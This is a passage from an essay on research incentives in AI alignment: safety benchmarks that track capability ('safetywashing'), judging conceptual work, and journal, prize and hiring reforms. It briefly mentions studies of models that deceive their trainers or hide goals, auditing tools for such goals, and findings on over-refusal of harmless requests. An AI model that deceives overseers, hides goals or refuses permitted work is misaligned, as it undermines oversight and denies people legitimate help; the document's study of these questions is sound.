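| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists requests for harmful content | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
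| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68, so the first three safety benchmarks in the table tracked capability at least as closely as capability benchmarks tracked each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks had this problem. A company could raise its score on such a benchmark just by training a bigger model, then present the result as safety progress, which the researchers call safetywashing.

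A small difference in the choice of score can matter a great deal. Suppose a model states how confident it is in each answer. The Brier score, a common measure of how good those statements are, adds two parts together:

average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p),

where c is the stated confidence and p is the share of answers that are right at that level of confidence. Lower is better. Only the first part shows whether the model knows how reliable it is. In an invented example, one model is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time, and another is 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. Both judge themselves perfectly, but they score 0.24 and 0.09, because the second part rewards the more accurate model. Across real language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. A measure based on the first part alone had a correlation of 0.20.

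These findings support the critics' suspicion that people were improving scores without necessarily making AI safer. But Ren and colleagues conclude from them that measurement should replace alignment theory, which they call "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research on machine learning. For most areas of safety, they set out plausible verbal arguments on both sides and found that these arguments poorly predicted which benchmarks would track capability.

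That conclusion goes further than the data. The study tested benchmarks, and a theorist who already doubted that pleasing users was the same as alignment could take the MT-Bench result as confirmation. The study also left out areas with no established benchmark, where researchers may have only verbal argument. And a high correlation with capability doesn't prove a benchmark invalid, because more capable models may really be better at avoiding misconceptions. Ren and colleagues point out that in that case the problem will probably shrink as models improve, and that safety researchers should work on something else.

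Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) later found further problems in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or ranked them unreliably. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked different models best. Correlations were near or below zero for some pairs of bias benchmarks and some pairs that tested whether models refuse harmful requests.

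Models' scores on BBQ, a widely used test of bias, correlated more closely with their scores on reasoning benchmarks than with their scores on other tests of bias. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Companies releasing a new model often report BBQ accuracy and no other measure of bias.

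Some safety tests behaved as intended. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which is the fault that over-refusal tests are meant to catch. Desai and colleagues also warn that two benchmarks may disagree because a concept such as bias has several aspects, and each benchmark measures a different one. Benchmark builders therefore need to say which aspect they are measuring, but many don't. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed about 210 benchmarks and found that only 38 percent based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) addresses the more basic question of whether a model's tendency to decline harmful requests is a single thing that a score could measure.

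Capability benchmarks have similar faults. Desai and colleagues couldn't distinguish tests of knowledge from tests of reasoning, and *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites an audit of 445 capability benchmarks that found weaknesses in nearly all of them. This weakens the contrast Lotfi and colleagues draw between capability and alignment. A mislabelled capability benchmark may still have been useful, because people wanted models to improve in general. But a safety benchmark that actually measures general ability can't show whether a model has become safer than its ability alone would predict.

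Ngo's essay *What just happened?* makes a similar complaint about alignment methods. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed ways of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and justified this as a first step towards supervising AI more capable than people. Ngo says researchers mostly never took the next step, while the training helped turn chatbots into products that attracted billions of dollars to AI. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers involved, thinks the training mattered much less to ChatGPT's success than Ngo suggests. Ren and colleagues, in *Safetywashing*, agree with Ngo that people passed off capability work as safety work, but they want better measurements, while Ngo wants more effort to understand intelligence.

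### Whether anyone can judge conceptual work

Even if scores have often misled people, argument may mislead them more. In an essay about getting AI to do alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. In some areas, success means improving an agreed number. In what he calls normal science, such as biology, judging a result takes more thought, but further experiments can test it and mathematical proof sometimes helps. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue about whether a claim is right. He puts much alignment work in this group, including strategies nobody can test yet and accounts of how AI could become dangerous.

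Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science but a rather weak record of judging conceptual research. Philosophers and political thinkers have made progress, but they still disagree about much after centuries of argument. Ngo is more hopeful, and told Marks that great researchers can tell for themselves whether their work is good. But researchers who are wrong may feel just as sure. If people do judge conceptual arguments badly, that is also a reason to doubt Wentworth's post, which relies on a conceptual argument about which problems matter most.

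Some problems become measurable over time. Researchers once discussed only in theory whether a model might deceive its trainers, but they can now test some of those ideas on real systems.

Carlsmith expects AI to take over checkable work more easily than conceptual work, because developers can train a system on a task once they can tell good results from bad. This would make the published record even more lopsided than Arb Research's counts suggest. He is not certain, because AI was already fairly good at philosophy when he wrote, and conceptual work doesn't have to wait for slow experiments. He also thinks that AI systems doing experimental research could help people test better ways of judging arguments, which would help conceptual work catch up. Ngo doubts that this would favour safety, because an AI system that is good at alignment research would also be good at making AI more capable.

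If Carlsmith is right, human researchers might move towards conceptual work even while the published record moves away from it. The employers MATS interviewed already expect Connectors to become more valuable for this reason. To get credit for conceptual work, researchers would still need readers able to judge it, and those readers might be busy with the many arguments written by AI.

Carlsmith's plan closely resembles one of the excuses Wentworth attributes to Carol, that work on easier problems will give us AI systems able to solve the harder ones. Carlsmith and Wentworth disagree about whether people can build such systems without first solving the hard part. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system as good at alignment research as the best humans without major advances that nobody can test, though he thinks the later steps to safe superintelligence will probably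 need conceptual work.

The time available also affects which research makes sense. Carlsmith wants to automate alignment research partly because people are slow and AI may improve very quickly. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* thought that universities might solve alignment in a hundred years when the world needs it solved in ten. But a short deadline favours quick experiments only if they add up to a solution. Somebody who agrees with Wentworth would say that ten years of work on the wrong problem would bring a solution no closer. Ngo advises researchers to panic less about short timelines.

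### Visible progress without a race

If everyone who solved a problem got equal credit, however late they finished, Bob would still have something to show his funder and Alice wouldn't. An idea that does badly on today's benchmarks would also still be at risk of being abandoned. Ren and colleagues blame safetywashing on the reputations of well-known safety researchers, on companies' public relations, and on applicants who describe their work as safety research to win grants. None of these requires a race to publish. Ngo blames money, prestige and closeness to power, and admits that these were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He does describe a race, but it is between companies trying to build advanced AI first.

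All of this fits a general preference for visible progress, which also caused most of the harm in the example of ten researchers choosing between two problems. The people in this dispute were not trying to measure the effect of priority, so their failure to mention it is weak evidence that priority has no effect. They may also take it for granted, as scientists in most fields do.

Lotfi and colleagues warn that a field may settle on whichever measure becomes popular first. Once a benchmark for hidden goals became popular, later teams would have to use it so that others could compare their results. Its authors could therefore gain far more from being first than biologists did from winning races to determine a protein's structure. That would be a strong reason to release a benchmark before it was ready, and the whole field might then have to keep using it despite its faults. A large company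 could still displace it by promoting a better one.

A shared score like the one Marks proposes could also make races easier to see, because everyone would know whose auditing tool was ahead. How much a team lost by being overtaken would depend on what the tools do. Fabien Roger, another commenter on Marks's post, expects that a tool will usually either expose a particular hidden goal almost every time or miss it almost every time, and that researchers will need different tools for different cases. If so, a team might lose little by coming second, as with benchmarks that catch different failures.

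## Attempts to change what earns credit

Journals, funders and conferences can change what earns credit without first settling which research matters most. A new alignment journal refuses papers that only present a benchmark and asks for negative results. Older schemes protect scooped papers, pay for partial ideas or make it easier to publish rough findings. Theoretical computer scientists are trying out new rules because AI has made theorems easy to produce. There is hardly any evidence yet on whether researchers behave differently under any of these schemes.

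### What the Alignment Journal accepts

The Alignment Journal, which began inviting papers in 2026, is the most direct attempt to give theoretical and conceptual alignment work a recognised venue. A submission's main claim should still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. A theorem can meet this standard, and so can "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim. The editors reject benchmark and dataset papers without review, along with evaluations of AI models that make no theoretical or conceptual advance.

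The editors would quickly reject Ines's benchmark, but they might accept her account of deference if she could make it precise. She might also find a qualified reader, since one of the senior editors, Vanessa Kosoy, leads the learning-theoretic agenda.

The journal's organisers want more negative results, and they list impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a reason the author can explain. Most of these are theoretical. An ordinary failed experiment still has to support a claim that will hold after the models it used are obsolete. Google DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders might not have met that standard. Ines's finding that another group's main effect vanished when she reworded the instructions might not have met it either, since it concerns a single benchmark. An organiser told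 a reader that the journal had no plans yet to accept replications of experiments, because the organisers wanted to start with a narrow scope. The journal therefore helps theoretical negative results most, and these were already the easiest to reward because other people can check a proof.

The editors also say that novelty "in the traditional strict sense" isn't always necessary, and that they will accept work that brings together existing ideas or applies them to a new field. The journal grew out of a series of alignment conferences whose organisers already held this view. When somebody asked about a paper collecting different fields' definitions of an agent, the organisers said they would love to see one (ILIAD, 2025). They cared whether at least a few researchers would find it much more useful than existing work.

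This helps a researcher who explains an old result well, but it may not help one who has just been beaten to a new result. The journal's standard is that every paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now, and a paper that repeats last month's theorem probably doesn't meet it. Authors must also post a preprint under their own names before they submit, which gives them a dated claim and as much reason as before to make it early. If the journal changes anything, it will be what people work on and which theoretical failures they write up.

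Authors who publish in the journal can't publish the same paper at a conference such as NeurIPS, although the journal will consider a much expanded version of a conference paper. That loss matters less to an established theorist than to a newcomer, who has to guess whether employers will have heard of the journal.

### Paid reviewers and reviewer abstracts

The Alignment Journal plans to pay reviewers, because few people can judge a difficult conceptual paper and those who can are busy. Under one suggested scale, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The organisers think it reasonable to spend about $3,000 on reviewing each paper, since a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000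 to produce.

One reviewer of each accepted paper also writes a "reviewer abstract", which appears beside the authors' own. It explains what the paper adds to earlier work, where it is weak and who should read it. If the authors can't agree to the wording, they can withdraw the paper. In one early example, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann told readers of a paper on decision theory that they might find the proofs anticlimactic, because the paper's contribution was to clarify a concept. An anonymous reviewer of another paper called its result a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known results.

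A hiring panel that couldn't follow either paper could learn a lot from those remarks. Reviewer abstracts might therefore reduce the failure to recognise conceptual solutions, which caused most of the harm in the ten-researcher example. They would matter less to employers who mainly trust recommendations from people they know, as many of the employers MATS interviewed did.

The organisers of ODYSSEY, the 2025 ILIAD conference, tried paying reviewers and having them write abstracts for the proceedings. Publishing nine papers in the first conference's proceedings had taken more than eight months. The organisers had randomly assigned reviews to people who had submitted papers, so reviewers often had to judge work outside their expertise. For ODYSSEY they offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for writing the abstract, which came to about $850 a paper.

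The organisers had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the abstracts, but there was very little conflict. The first reviews arrived promptly. Replies after the conference were slower, perhaps because nobody earned more for answering quickly, or because the conference deadline had passed. When the organisers described the trial, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked participants what they thought of the scheme.

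The trial shows that some reviewers will write frank abstracts and that authors will accept them. It wasn't designed to test whether anyone chose a different problem or published a failure they would otherwise have withheld. The journal doesn't yet provide evidence on either question. It planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, but it isn't clear whether that happened.

### How a new journal could create a new target

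One reader of the journal's early plans argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical, and asked whether the journal would publish very speculative philosophy. An organiser was sympathetic but replied that publishing in fields with less objective standards is risky for a new technical journal, and that seeming even slightly soft could hurt it at the start. Because the journal, like its authors, needs the respect of other academics, it has a reason to prefer conceptual work that comes with mathematics.

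Authors could respond by adding a theorem to an idea that doesn't need one. Reviewers can check that the theorem follows from its definitions, but the definitions may leave out what made the original question hard. Safety benchmarks have a similar problem.

The organisers know that the journal could become another source of prestige for researchers to compete for. They plan awards such as a paper of the year to attract the best work while still accepting a fairly broad range. They concede that editors would then confer much of the prestige, through a process that is less transparent and harder to appeal than ordinary review. They also plan to announce papers while they are under review, so outsiders will be able to tell which ones were never published. Most feedback on this has been favourable, but researchers with risky ideas have more reason than others to dislike a public rejection.

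Another reader wondered what would happen if AI companies offered the journal money to try to make capability evaluations more prestigious. An organiser thought the risk of bias would outweigh the benefit. One philanthropic fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, is paying for most of the journal's first year. A larger and more varied group of donors would make such offers easier to refuse.

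### Protection for scooped papers

Some biology journals have tried to reduce the penalty for publishing second. Since 2018, *PLOS Biology* has been willing to consider a scooped paper submitted within six months of the rival paper's publication. *eLife* adopted a similar policy of not rejecting a paper because another team published the same finding while *eLife* was considering it.

These policies address the cause of much of the penalty for being scooped, since the scooped papers in Hill and Stein's data lost citations mostly because they ended up in less prominent journals. But scientists will slow down only if they know about the policies and believe editors will follow them.

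The best evidence on how scoop protection affects quality is still Tiokhin's simulation, in which giving the second team more credit led to larger samples. Simulated scientists always respond to rewards. Testing whether real scientists do would require comparing how long teams spent on similar projects before and after a journal adopted scoop protection.

Protecting teams that report a result second could worsen problem choice in alignment, because the fear of being scooped keeps some researchers away from crowded benchmark topics. A journal that wanted more careful benchmarks might still accept that drawback. But a journal's promise can do little about credit on LessWrong, where readers have usually seen the first result before an editor decides about the second.

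### Prizes for partial answers

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, held a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Wentworth's imaginary Alice gave up on. Entrants proposed training methods and could win without solving the whole problem. The center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

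Most of the proposals explored approaches the center had already considered, though several contained new tricks or counterexamples. Many people also had the same ideas as each other. The center grouped the winning entries by idea and credited everyone in the group, so being the first or only person with an idea mattered much less than it would have in a race to publish.

The contest is the best available sign that people will work on a conceptual problem if somebody offers quick credit for it. Besides the money, entrants could find out within a couple of months whether an idea survived, instead of waiting years for researchers in the field to decide. This was possible because the center had already published a long report on possible strategies and the counterexamples that defeated them, and its staff read every entry. Few conceptual problems have such well-prepared judges, and Ines's question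 about deference is not one of them.

We can't tell from the number of entries how many people would have worked on the problem anyway, or how many stayed with it once the prizes had gone. A contest that lasts two months also favours ideas that people can develop in that time. The contest may have had its clearest effect on when people shared their ideas, because entrants had a reason to write down half-formed proposals that they might otherwise have kept to themselves until they had a full solution. Banerjee and colleagues' model supports giving this kind of credit for each step.

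### Research notes

Companies and forums can also get more results released by making them easier to write up. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes short updates on preliminary work and asks readers to treat them like remarks at a laboratory meeting. Google DeepMind published its negative results on sparse autoencoders in a similar series. LessWrong has a section for quick posts that don't need to be full essays.

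Notes like these could lead researchers to publish the kind of null result that most of the TESS researchers never wrote up. They don't affect which problems researchers choose, because the project is usually over by the time anyone writes a note. They could slow publication, because a researcher who has claimed an idea in a note can take her time over the full paper, or speed it up, because she can rush out a note to claim an idea she has barely tested.

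Readers have to trust a note that leaves out most of the details, and they are more likely to trust DeepMind's team than an unknown researcher. Nobody has measured how many failures researchers disclose through such notes.

### When AI makes theorems cheap

The problem is sharper in theoretical computer science, because AI can now produce publishable theorems in large numbers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI makes it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. The previous two meetings each received about 800 submissions, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules.

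Each author may now appear on at most five submissions. Authors' names are public, and papers must be posted publicly on arXiv before the deadline. At least one author must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the work to the reviewers. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

By November the public list held 1,665 papers, according to STOC, slightly more than the top of the expected range. The final number may be lower because the deadline for the talks had not yet passed, and any paper without a talk counts as withdrawn. The limit of five papers may have prevented many more submissions, or it may have made almost no difference because few people would want to submit more than five.

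The recorded talk does more to change what earns credit, because having a correct proof before anyone else is no longer enough if none of the authors can explain it. The organisers say they still mainly evaluate the paper, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) expect the talks to discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts, but worry about authors who aren't native English speakers. They also think the limit on submissions could hurt students whose advisers write many papers.

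The organisers want authors to submit complete papers instead of drafts rushed to meet the deadline, but Fortnow and Gasarch suspect that public posting will unintentionally lead some authors to hold back their work. Authors used to be able to submit a preliminary result and extend it in private, because reviewers were not supposed to build on it. Now any rival can read the paper and use AI to find the extension first.

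Banerjee and colleagues' two-step example shows why. Let p be the chance that a researcher who holds back the first step finishes the second before her equally able rival finishes the first. Extending their calculation, she gains by holding back if

credit for second step / credit for first step > 2(1 − p) / p.

In the original example p was one third, which gives a threshold of four. Suppose AI makes the second step four times as fast as the first for both researchers. Then p rises to 0.8, and holding back is the better choice even if the second step earns only a little more than half as much credit as the first. Researchers therefore have a strong reason to withhold a result that can be extended quickly.

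Machine learning conferences are also receiving many more papers, but have chosen different limits. STOC's organisers report that ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before. ICLR allows each author 20 papers, or only one if the author has never published at a major AI conference. A newcomer to alignment with a finished benchmark and a half-finished conceptual paper would presumably submit the benchmark.

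### Three papers per candidate

*How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a proposal by a group of theory faculty to change hiring. Committees would consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three later ones, chosen by the candidate. They would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example by asking for a blackboard talk.

Limiting how many papers a hiring committee counts could lead researchers to write fewer, better ones. Suppose a researcher has 36 months before she applies for jobs. Each paper takes a month to set up, and its quality after m more months of work is 1 − e^(−m/6). If the committee adds up the quality of all her papers, she does best by writing nine, with three months of work after setup and a quality of 0.39 each. If it counts only three papers, she does best by writing three, with eleven months of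 work after setup and a quality of 0.84 each.

The limit removes the pressure to publish often, but it could make a researcher more anxious about each race to be first. Each paper now takes her a year, which gives rivals longer to scoop it, and losing one paper in three hurts much more than losing one in nine. She might rush her papers, or she might look for topics on which she has no rivals. If she looked for such topics, the limit would favour conceptual work, particularly with a committee willing to spend an hour finding out whether her ideas make sense.

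The proposal is too new to have results, but similar limits already exist. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that candidates for many European jobs and grants attach about three papers, and that the German and Dutch research funders judge track records in a similar way. Young theorists in Europe therefore have reason to care only about their best three. Huiberts expects the practice to calm people who fear being scooped and feel they must join the rush for AI-generated proofs. This expectation is based on incentives, and nobody has compared what people study with and without such limits. Every committee Huiberts sat on used the three-paper format, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did.

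A limit on papers works only if somebody reads them. When Fortnow ran a department, he once asked applicants for a single paper, but he isn't sure someone always read it. He also expects people to word their disclosures of AI use carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once committees start judging candidates by them.

Committees would also need to announce the change to researchers well before the job market opens. *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) urges mathematicians to decide now which activities they want to encourage and to name them in this year's job advertisements. Alignment employers could do the same without waiting for a new journal. If they promised in their advertisements to read one failed project as carefully as one successful paper, applicants would have a reason to write up the failure.

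Cheap AI reviewing may make human judgement more valuable in the meantime. The Alignment Journal describes a trial at AAAI, a large AI conference, in which an AI system reviewed 22,977 papers for less than a dollar each. In a survey, participants rated its reviews above human ones on six of nine measures. The system was especially good at finding technical errors but weak at judging novelty and significance. If that pattern lasts, correct results will become easier to certify, but worthwhile questions will stay hard to recognise. Schemes that only make checking faster would then help benchmarks and theorems more than they help Ines's work on deference.
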